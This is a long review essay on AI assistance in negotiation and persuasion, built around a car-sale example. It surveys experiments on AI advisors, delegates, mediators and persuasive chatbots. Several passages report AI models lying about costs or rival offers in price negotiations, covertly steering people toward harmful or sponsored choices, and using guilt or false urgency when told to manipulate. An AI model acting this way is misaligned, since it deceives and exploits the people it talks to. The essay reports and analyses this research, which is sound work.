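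At the March 2025 AI summit of Harvard's Program on Negotiation, Harang Ju of MIT presented a plan for a closer test. The abstract in the program's *PON AI Summit* describes a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers committed to their design before collecting data. Pairs of people negotiate by chat. Some participants get no AI, some get suggested messages that only improve fluency, and others get suggestions that also aim at warmth or dominance. The fluency condition is a useful control because people may get better deals simply by writing more clearly. The abstract gives no results, but Ju expected AI to improve both the value of deals and how fair they felt, with the best style depending on the person. For the car sale, the most informative pairs would be those in which only one person received suggestions.

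The best-known field evidence on live AI suggestions comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), studied 5,172 support agents as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies during customer chats. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less experienced agents gained the most. The study shows that live suggestions can work in a real job, but not who would gain from them in a negotiation, because a support agent and a customer both want the problem fixed and have little to divide between them. A support agent who learns that a customer is in a hurry can help faster, while a car salesperson can use the same information to hold out for a higher price.

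### Three traders with the same AI

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu and colleagues tested AI help during bargaining. The 243 participants played in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the program picked one of them at random to make the trade.

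Each group played three games in random order, one with an advisor, one with a coach and one with a delegate. Gemini 2.5 Flash filled all three roles. On every turn, players chose whether to use the AI, and nobody could see whether another player's offer came from it.

The researchers measured each group's surplus as a fraction of the most it could have created. In an earlier study, groups without AI averaged 0.537.

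| Mode available | Change in group surplus | p before correction | p after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.006 | 0.888 | 1.000 |
| Coach | +0.026 | 0.506 | 1.000 |
| Delegate | +0.084 | 0.033 | 0.100 |

Here p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the AI had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Testing three modes makes it more likely that at least one will have a low p by chance, so the correction multiplies the smallest p by three. After correction, none of the modes had a significant effect. For individual players, access to the delegate added 0.028 (p = 0.067 before correction and 0.20 after). 65% of players let the delegate make any offers, and dividing 0.028 by that proportion gives an estimated gain of 0.043 for those who did (p = 0.18 after correction). Part of that gain may have come from other people's use of the delegate.

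People still liked the advisor best, with 44% saying they would choose it for another game and 19% saying they would choose the delegate.

*Choose Your Agent* attributes the advisor's weak results to players not fully following its good advice. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help created 3.20 units of joint surplus on average, compared with 2.68 for those that players in the same games made alone. But players used the advisor for only 55% of their offers, and they changed 29% of the recommendations they asked for, more often making the trade smaller than larger. They paid even less attention to the coach. Only about 30% changed an offer after reading its criticism, and players deciding whether to accept an offer kept their first choice 96% of the time.

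But dilution cannot be the whole explanation. Accepted offers made with the advisor's help created almost as much surplus as those made by the delegate (3.20 against 3.29), and there were about as many of them (158 against 160). The gap was larger for offers people made without AI, which created 3.11 in delegate games and 2.68 in advisor games. Delay probably also played a part. The model took more than ten seconds to respond, and players had only 60 seconds to make an offer, so those with an advisor or coach had less time to think about the advice.

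One result is encouraging but inconclusive for people in the car buyer's position. In games where the delegate was available, players who never used it for an offer ended up with 21.6% more surplus than players in the earlier study without AI, though this difference was not significant either (p = 0.054 before correction and 0.16 after). They also did slightly better than the delegate's users. But they had chosen to do without AI, and good bargainers may have been more likely to make that choice. People who ignored the advisor did slightly worse than the earlier players, which suggests that good offers from the AI were not enough to help everyone.

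The chip game gave whole groups access to the AI, so it was not a clean test of one-sided help. The players without help had turned it down, whereas the car buyer never had the choice. A clean test would give AI to one randomly chosen player in some groups and compare the other players' results with those of players in groups without AI. The game also left out most of what a live assistant works with, since players exchanged offers and short reasons instead of talking freely.

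Hiding the AI may have affected the results too. Zhu and colleagues warn that the benefits to other players could disappear if people knew about the AI and became defensive. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) offers some evidence from a game in which players faced one opponent labelled as AI and one labelled as human. In two-person deals, players kept an average of 5.37 points with the "AI" and 5.26 with the "human". The estimated difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.089), so the label did not clearly change how people split a deal. These figures cover only completed deals, though, and a label could also affect whom people choose to deal with.

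### When one side's AI is stronger

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 Anthropic employees for a week in December 2025. The company's AI, Claude, first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what style. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. Each person had $100 to spend. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

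Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone's agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5 instead, the company's smallest model. People did not know which model represented them.

Users of Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals each than Haiku's users did (p = 0.001), which suggests that Opus found trades that Haiku missed. Across 161 items that sold in at least two versions of the experiment, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item on average, about 13% of the mean price of $20.05, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38, so the seller's extra $27 was the buyer's loss.

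People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Ratings that leaned in opposite directions could have cancelled out in those averages, but participants' preferences also gave no clear sign that they had noticed. After seeing their results from all four markets, 17 of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other preferred their results with Opus, and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split like that would often occur by chance.

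The car buyer would have even less to go on. A buyer who pays $17,000 knows the other car costs $18,000, so the deal looks like a $1,000 saving. The buyer never learns that the dealer would have taken $14,000, so they can't work out that the dealer got three quarters of the surplus. Every price in the bargaining zone beats the buyer's alternative, so even a very uneven split can feel like a success.

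Anthropic found that telling an agent to be aggressive made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the effect was no longer significant once Anthropic accounted for that. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), which analyzed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, found a different result. Competitors wrote the agents' prompts, and the researchers scored each prompt for warmth and dominance. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more value within the deals they made, while warmer prompts were associated with better outcomes overall. The study's much larger sample would have made small effects easier to detect. The competitors were also trying to write winning strategies, whereas an Anthropic employee might just have told Claude to "negotiate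 hard and lowball at first".

Both sides in Project Deal had agents, so the experiment measured the effect of having a weaker AI rather than no AI. Its main lesson for the car sale is that a gap in bargaining ability can cost people money without their noticing. The size of the effect may not carry over. Thirteen per cent of a $16,000 car would be about $2,080, more than half of the surplus, and results from a market for ping-pong balls and used bikes don't show that a dealer could get that much. The agents also acted alone, while a salesperson may ignore or change the assistant's suggestions.

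### AI against trained negotiators

*PieArena* reports how GPT-5, a model from 2025, did when it bargained directly against business students who had just taken a negotiation course.

In one scenario, the students sold a property to GPT-5 and negotiated only the price. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 negotiations. It had a significant advantage both on its own and with extra software that tracked the negotiation and planned each round. A salesperson who took the same share in the car sale would get about $16,410, roughly $410 more than the even split.

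The other scenario was a job offer with several terms, such as salary and start date. Across 40 negotiations, the students took 53.8% of the surplus and GPT-5 took 46.2%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.27). GPT-5 had its planning software in all of these negotiations.

The two tests differed in more than the kind of deal, so they do not establish that AI is better at haggling over price than at trading several issues. Students did the property sale in class, always as sellers. They did the job negotiation at home, in either role, just after a lesson on deals with several issues, which may explain their better result. The comparison does at least show that a model's advantage over people in one kind of deal need not hold in another.

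A price negotiation also gives a model more opportunity to lie. In talks between AI models, o4-mini-high lied in 6.4% of cases when there were several issues and 46.8% when price was the only issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 23.3% and 50.4% of cases, respectively. *PieArena* suggests that models lie more about price because claims about costs, urgency or rival offers are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponents also tended to take slightly more of the surplus. Part of an AI's advantage on price could therefore come from bluffs that a careful salesperson would not repeat.

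A weak model can hurt the side it represents. In a negotiation in *LLM Rationalis?*, the seller would accept as little as $225,000. Pairs of people settled at $230,000, the middle of the bargaining zone. Two small OpenAI models drifted towards $225,000 whichever side they were on, which left the seller with no gain over its minimum. Several models playing the seller also revealed their lowest price early, despite being told not to. A salesperson might do better without advice from such a model.

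### Knowing what the other side wants

A live assistant is appealing largely because of what it might find out about the counterpart. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* tested whether such knowledge helps, using AI agents that negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 trials of each arrangement. They scored each agent's result from 0, its walk-away point, to 1, its ideal deal.

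| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is quite secure, at more than three times its reported standard error, but the seller's loss is less certain, at about 1.7 times. It is safer to conclude that the knowledge did not help the seller and may have done some harm.

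The agents understood the lists, and they named the other side's priorities early and usually correctly in their reasoning. Sellers then moved their offers towards what the buyer wanted without getting anything in return. When a seller gave up its preferred model or interior, the final price was about the same as when the buyer had given way. Prices followed the first number that either side proposed far more closely than how much each side cared about price. Making the agents write down a concession and a demand before each offer did not make the deals more efficient, and among informed agents it raised the failure rate from 13% to 20%.

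In the car sale, this would be like an assistant telling the salesperson that the buyer wants winter tyres, and the salesperson including them for free. The buyer gains $500 and the dealer loses $200, so the surplus grows by $300. A dealer who buys information to claim more of the surplus can end up creating value for the customer.

That result should only partly reassure buyers. The sellers learned the buyer's priorities but not the most the buyer would pay, which would be easier to exploit. An experienced salesperson may also make better use of those priorities than the models did. The experiment used Qwen3-235B and repeated the tests with DeepSeek-R1, both released in 2025. A stronger model might learn to ask for something in return.

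### Giving both sides an assistant

The most obvious remedy for a one-sided advantage is to give the buyer an assistant too. Any overall benefit depends on whether the assistants increase the total value of the deal or only help each side claim a larger share of it.

In this example with invented figures, an assistant costs $20 per sale and lets one side take 60% of the $4,000 surplus if the other side has no assistant. If both sides have one, the assistants cancel each other out. Each cell gives the dealer's gain, then the buyer's.

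| | Buyer has no assistant | Buyer has an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer has no assistant | $2,000, $2,000 | $1,600, $2,380 |
| Dealer has an assistant | $2,380, $1,600 | $1,980, $1,980 |

Each side is $380 better off with an assistant, whatever the other side does, so both will want one. But if both have one, each ends up $20 worse off than if neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If the two assistants also find the $300 gain from the winter tyres and split it equally, each side gets $2,130, which is $130 more than if neither had an assistant.

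Rana found that when both sides had AI, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than when neither had it, and the two sides' gains differed by only 2.2%. They also shared 28.7% more information. If those results held in general, giving both sides AI would be a nearly ideal remedy.

By contrast, the advisor games in *Choose Your Agent* gave every player access to an advisor, and group surplus rose by just 0.006. Time is one likely reason for the difference. Rana's executives had 2.5 hours of training and an hour to prepare, while the chip traders had less than a minute for each offer. A car buyer may therefore gain more from spending an evening preparing with a chatbot than from hearing its advice through an earpiece at the dealership. Preparation would also give the buyer a list of things to ask for besides a lower price.

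The gains also depend on the quality of the model. *PieArena* had two copies of the same model negotiate a job offer. Pairs of GPT-5 created 96% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 87% for pairs of students. Pairs of Claude Opus 4.5 created 80%, significantly less than the students, although planning software raised that to 90%. So two assistants may leave more value unclaimed than two people would.

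Even when both sides have an AI assistant, one side's may be better. In Project Deal, everyone had an agent, but those with the weaker one still got worse prices. A car dealership could pay for the best model and give it records of thousands of its own sales. The buyer's assistant would have the public prices of similar cars, but not the lowest prices this dealer accepted last month. Giving the buyer an assistant could therefore reduce the dealer's advantage without removing it, while making the negotiation feel even.

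### A confidential AI between the parties

An AI could also work for both sides at once. An information fiduciary is an intermediary that each side can confide in, under rules that prevent it from using or revealing what that side tells it to that side's disadvantage. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a language model in this role after the parties had made a deal. The negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed the procedure in 1985 and called it a "post-settlement settlement".

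Waiting until the price is agreed is meant to make it safe for both sides to be honest. Before then, a buyer who needs the car by Friday has good reason to hide the deadline, because the dealer could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on $16,000, the buyer can mention Friday without risking a higher price, and the dealer can admit to wanting a quick sale. A neutral party that hears both can then add a Friday handover to the contract. If either side dislikes the new version, the original deal stands.

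An earlier auction experiment, which Yang and Nyarko cite, supports this reasoning. Suppliers competing for a contract knew which location the buyer would value most. When asked before the auction, 42% recommended that location, compared with 94% of winning suppliers asked afterwards, when the information could no longer lower their price.

Yang and Nyarko recruited 344 people online in January 2026 and paired them to negotiate the sale of a web domain. A geography teacher had bought it by mistake, and a small-business owner wanted it. Some pairs kept the deal they reached. In the others, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person privately after the deal and then drafted a revised agreement, which took effect only if both accepted it.

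Both people accepted the AI's proposed revision in 65 of 75 pairs, one person accepted it in nine, and both rejected it in one. The price stayed the same in 73 of the 75 proposals and fell in two. The AI added other terms, such as when to close, how to pay and who would handle the transfer. Every AI proposal included some of these terms, compared with only 16% of the same pairs' original deals. People who had the AI step rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who did not, and its fairness at 5.55 compared with 4.84.

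Older software for the same purpose did much worse. In a 2016 study of 163 pairs that had left value unclaimed, only 21 improved their deals afterwards. That system based its suggestions on preferences people had stated before negotiating, and the pairs had to reopen talks to use the suggestions. GPT-4.1 asked about preferences after the deal and wrote the new agreement itself, so each person only had to answer questions and accept or reject the new agreement.

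The high acceptance rate does not prove that the revisions were worth much. Nobody carried out the agreements, and the main results were ratings people gave immediately afterwards. Participants were told that their bonus of up to $3 would depend on the whole agreement, not just the price, which gave them a reason to accept a more detailed contract. The comparison group had no interview, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing that the proposal was good for both sides. The researchers acknowledge this problem. The experiment also covered only one scenario, with small stakes.

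Even if the revisions created value, this kind of mediator would not return what one side had already gained from its AI assistant. Suppose that after a false "anxious" alert, the salesperson holds out and the buyer pays $17,500 instead of $16,000. The AI mediator then finds that the dealer wants the car off the lot today, which would be worth $250 to the dealer and a $50 inconvenience to the buyer. It proposes a same-day handover in exchange for the winter tyres. This leaves the dealer $50 better off and the buyer $450 better off, so both accept. The buyer's total gain is now $950, which is still $1,050 less than if they had paid $16,000 and got no tyres, yet they may leave feeling that the deal was fair.

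A mediator that set the price itself could address how the surplus is split, but both sides would have a reason to mislead it. Suppose it chose the midpoint between their stated limits. If the dealer honestly gave a minimum of $14,000 and the buyer a maximum of $18,000, the price would be $16,000. A buyer who claimed a limit of $16,000 would bring the price down to $15,000. But if the dealer also exaggerated, claiming to need $16,500, the mediator would find no possible deal and both sides would lose the whole surplus. The salesperson's live assistant would help here too, because the dealer could use its estimate of the buyer's limit to judge how far to exaggerate without losing the deal.

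Both sides would also have to trust whoever runs the mediator. In Yang and Nyarko's experiment, the AI that wrote the proposal read both private interviews, so confidentiality depended on what it put in the text. For example, proposing a Friday handover may reveal that one side has a Friday deadline, which could cost that side money if the price is not yet fixed. Legal critics of treating companies as information fiduciaries argue that a company cannot be loyal to its users while also serving its shareholders. Defenders reply that the law already handles people who owe duties to several parties. A car buyer might reasonably share the critics' doubts if the dealership were paying for the mediator.

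## Persuasion experiments and what they imply for coaching

A salesperson can also raise the price by changing what the buyer believes about the car or the alternatives. Researchers have measured how well AI changes people's beliefs and choices, but in nearly all the experiments the AI writes to them directly and at length. A live assistant can only advise the salesperson, who may pass on only a few of its words.

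### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a randomly assigned AI or human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. They were not told whether the persuader was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic instead.

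| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The last row compares debaters to AI in the second experiment alone, while the other rows pool all three experiments. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

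The AI that had beaten the debaters coached 43 of them over two four-hour sessions. They practised against it and looked up what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable factual claims, but they became only 1.0 point more persuasive, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5). The coaching took place between conversations, so the experiment tested training with AI, not live prompts.

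In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3p.

Earlier research showed a less clear advantage for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between models and people, and results varied widely between studies. Hackenburg and colleagues used newer models and long conversations, which may explain their clearer result.

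The effects also fade. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading would not help the car buyer, because the effect only has to last until the buyer signs the contract.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in everyday chatbot use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used as an ordinary assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, in one randomly chosen group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation.

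The eight weeks of hints moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance (−1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, the hints had a small but statistically significant effect, about a tenth the size of the conversation's.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up, and 40% of the covert group never saw an argument about it. But even those who did see one moved only about a fifth as far as people who had the open conversation. The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose everyday chats gave the AI more openings saw more than twice as many arguments, but their views didn't change more than other people's did.

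The car buyer has less protection than these users did, because the price is certain to come up. The buyer also knows that the salesperson is trying to persuade them, and only the AI's part is hidden, so the sale is more like the open conversation than the hints. The weak effect of short messages is more reassuring, because a live assistant's suggestions are even shorter, but a salesperson can turn a short suggestion into a long argument.

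### What makes AI persuasive

In the debate experiments, the AI averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that false claims persuade too. People were also poor at noticing false claims. How strongly they felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false.

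The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. The reported increase implies that debaters went from about three claims per conversation to about five after coaching, but the restricted AI made more than twice as many and persuaded people no better. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that whether telling a model to rely on information helps depends heavily on the model.

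Personal information about the listener seems to help an AI more than a person. In Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some debaters received basic demographic facts about their opponent. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human debaters about 64% of the time, according to the magazine Reason. Without the facts, GPT-4 did about as well as a person. Human debaters gained nothing from the facts. A salesperson may also gain little from a profile of the buyer unless the assistant turns it into an argument.

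Developers can also train a model to sell. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes Javo, a sales chatbot that Tannenbaum's employer trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training used pairs of sellers' replies from similar points in conversations. Javo was trained to favour replies that were followed by progress, such as a booking, over replies after which the customer left. In a randomised trial on 100 websites, visitors who used the chat bought something or became sales leads 21.6% more often with Javo than with a general-purpose model that had the same interface and product data. On the 20 sites with human chat staff, however, Javo only matched the staff's rate (11.26% against 11.20%).

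This kind of training rewards whatever the model says before a sale, true or not. Javo's developers therefore needed a separate set of 34,000 examples to teach it not to offer unauthorised discounts or make claims that weren't in the catalogue. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports a similar warning from researchers that chatbots optimised for political persuasion may increasingly use misleading information.

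### When the AI has a hidden aim

In other experiments, the AI appeared to be helping people while secretly steering them. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions with one good option and three harmful ones. In the financial scenarios, about 61% of decisions shifted towards a harmful option when the AI had a hidden aim. For the neutral AI, the paper reports 28.3% in its results and 35.8% in its abstract, both far below 61%. Also giving the AI with a hidden aim a list of psychological tactics did not lead to more harmful choices.

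Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran a larger test with a more realistic choice. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book they expected to receive. Most of the readers did not know that the researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored.

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
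|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

A chatbot without instructions to persuade made little difference, but the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The warning and labels did not reduce that share significantly. Hiding the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive but made its persuasion harder to detect.

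Adding caveats about the other books was the tactic most strongly linked to success, and describing those books briefly and flatly came second. The models chose their own tactics, so this correlation does not prove that the tactics caused the success. In the car sale, the equivalent of adding caveats would be casting doubt on the $18,000 car at the other dealership.

An AI can also use persuasion to help people. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. Presenting the chatbot as a bank's and disclosing the bank's interest did not weaken its influence. Human advisers with a financial incentive also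 steered people, but significantly less.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested whether manipulative tactics make an AI more effective. It recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some talked to a version of Gemini 3 Pro that had a covert goal and was told to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. Others talked to a version that had the goal but was told not to deceive them. A third group read cards that favoured one side.

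On public policy, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% from the version that wasn't. Both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them. In finance and health, the instructions to manipulate made the AI more effective on some measures. A dealership could still get manipulative advice without asking for it, since an instruction to get the highest price might be enough.

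### Changing beliefs and changing prices

None of these experiments measured how much money a person conceded while bargaining. A 13-point change in someone's opinion of a policy cannot be converted into dollars on the price of a car. The charity experiment did involve money, but people were giving away pennies from a bonus. They also had no competing offer to compare the request with, whereas the car buyer has a firm alternative at $18,000.

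Changes in belief also did not always carry over to spending. Akbulut and colleagues gave people the chance to commit part of a bonus to whatever they now favoured. The AI changed beliefs about policy, finance and health, but finance was the only area where it made people significantly more likely to commit money.

The book experiment suggests why. Afterwards, people could keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between people who had faced a persuasive chatbot and people who had not. The researchers take this as a sign that the persuaded people were truly convinced. But it also means the chatbot changed which book people chose without making them value it more. A live assistant might therefore be better at steering a buyer towards a more profitable car or an extended warranty than at getting them to pay more for the car they came to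 see.

Persuasion can still affect the price by changing the most a buyer will pay. Whether that hurts the buyer depends largely on whether the claims are true. Suppose the salesperson truthfully points out that this car has new brakes, which the other car lacks, and the brakes are worth $400 to the buyer. The buyer's limit rises to $18,400, and they may pay more than they would have otherwise. But buying this car at any price below that limit is still better for them than buying the other one.

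If the salesperson falsely claims that the other car needs $1,000 of repairs, the buyer's limit rises to $19,000. If they then agree on $18,500, the buyer believes they have saved $500 but has actually paid $500 more than an equally good car would have cost. Hard bargaining alone could not get the buyer to pay this much, because a buyer who knew the facts would leave at any price above $18,000.

### When a salesperson relays the advice

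A live assistant lacks much of what made AI persuasive in these experiments. AI lost its advantage over debaters when its messages were limited to about 50 words, and the in-ear assistant described earlier whispers only one to three words. The advice may also arrive too late, and the salesperson may ignore it.

But salespeople talk, and people speak several times faster than the debaters' typing speed of about 34 words a minute. A salesperson is more likely to struggle to think of the right fact than to get the words out, and an assistant can supply a fact in very few words. "Brakes replaced March" is enough to start a persuasive argument. Still, supplying facts may not make a salesperson more persuasive, since the coached debaters made more claims but became little or no more persuasive.

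AI's advantage in writing may not carry over to speech either. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) tested an AI that made sales calls using a playbook learned from top human sellers. In blind comparisons, it came close to human agents on the routine parts of a call but did worse at persuading customers and answering objections. This result may not apply to live assistants, because the models tested are now more than a year old and a salesperson using an assistant can deliver the AI's arguments with their own voice and timing.

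It is unclear how much a human presence adds to persuasion. In most of the debate experiments' conversations with human persuaders, the persuaders relied more on stories, shared values or listening than on facts, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But the conversations took place by text between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that rapport may matter more face to face.

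Having a person deliver the AI's advice may also avoid customers' distrust of machines. Tannenbaum cites a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers when customers did not know they were talking to one. Telling customers that beforehand cut purchases by more than 79.7%. But Javo identified itself as an AI and still raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no chatbot. The car buyer hears the AI's argument from a person and has no reason to think a machine wrote it.

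The salesperson's stake could make the advice more or less harmful. A salesperson on commission has a reason to repeat a misleading line that works, but one who will see the buyer again at the next service, or who could lose their job over a complaint, has a reason to leave it out. The chatbots in the steering experiments sent their messages directly, so no one in between could leave anything out.

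### Experiments on people with AI help

Few experiments have given human persuaders live help from an AI. *SalesRLAgent* (2025) describes one of the closest examples. The system's developers randomly assigned 217 sales representatives to work with or without a tool that estimated the chance of a sale during a conversation and advised on objections. After 90 days and 12,433 conversations, they reported that the group with the tool had 43.2% more conversions and 14% larger deals than the group without it.

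That is a very large effect, and researchers with no stake in the product need to confirm it. A few exceptional salespeople in one group could account for part of it. The system also helped staff spot promising customers, so some of the gain may have come from spending time on the right people. We also can't tell from the size of a deal whether customers bought more or paid more for the same thing. Customer satisfaction rose by 9%, but customers who didn't know they had overpaid could still be satisfied.

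An assistant can increase sales without changing anyone's mind. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (2025) presents software that recommends when to give up on a call. When the researchers applied it to real sales conversations, it cut the time spent on failed calls by 54% while keeping nearly all the sales. They estimated that using the saved time for new calls could raise expected sales by up to 37%. They note that it is still unknown how salespeople would respond to such recommendations.

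People and AI can also divide a call between them. Temple University's *When and How Artificial Intelligence Augments Employee Creativity* describes an experiment in which a chatbot handled the scripted opening of telemarketing calls and 40 human agents took over to persuade the customer. Across 3,144 calls, credit-card conversions almost doubled. Experienced agents benefited most, while beginners felt overwhelmed. In the customer-support study discussed earlier, though, less experienced agents gained the most from live suggestions. The results may differ because a handover leaves beginners with only the hard part of the call, while live suggestions help them with it.

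A much larger trial, registered by Bloom and Moore (2026) in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, may give better evidence. It covers thousands of sales and support workers at a large technology company, which randomly gave some of them AI tools, including assistants that listen to calls and suggest what to say. All the workers who dealt with a given customer were in the same group, so the researchers can also compare customer outcomes. They plan to measure sales and customers' satisfaction, later dealings with the company and business success. The registration contains no results, and because the workers received several tools at once, the trial may not show how much the live suggestions contributed.

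## When advice becomes manipulation

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or misuses a person's judgment. A salesperson can raise the price a buyer will pay by truthfully mentioning new brakes or by inventing a fault in a competing car, and both would count as successes in a persuasion experiment. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sets out the main answers.

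### Five accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which affects people in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. A salesperson who asks for a signature because an assistant has detected tiredness in the buyer's voice fits this definition, since the buyer doesn't know the reason for the timing. The definition also covers framing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told that 90% survive it than when told that 10% die.

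Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation can be completely open. In one example, from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter to visit New York. He keeps telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she goes, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in has simply acted on a bad reason.

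Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is. Suppose a salesperson promotes a more expensive car by saying "imagine what your colleagues would think", and the buyer sees through it. On this account the salesperson did not manipulate the buyer, although the same words would have been manipulation if the buyer had been less alert. Counting failed attempts to hide an influence as manipulation would solve that problem, but the father would still be a counterexample.

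Another common idea, that manipulation bypasses reason, covers almost nothing a salesperson says. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if it worked as well as people imagine, because a message nobody noticed would make people want a drink without any thought. A looser version that includes every non-rational influence would make dressing up for a job interview manipulation, since one day's clothes tell an employer little about the candidate. Many lies also depend on the victim's reasoning. A buyer who hears about an invented rival bidder and offers more is reasoning well from a false premise.

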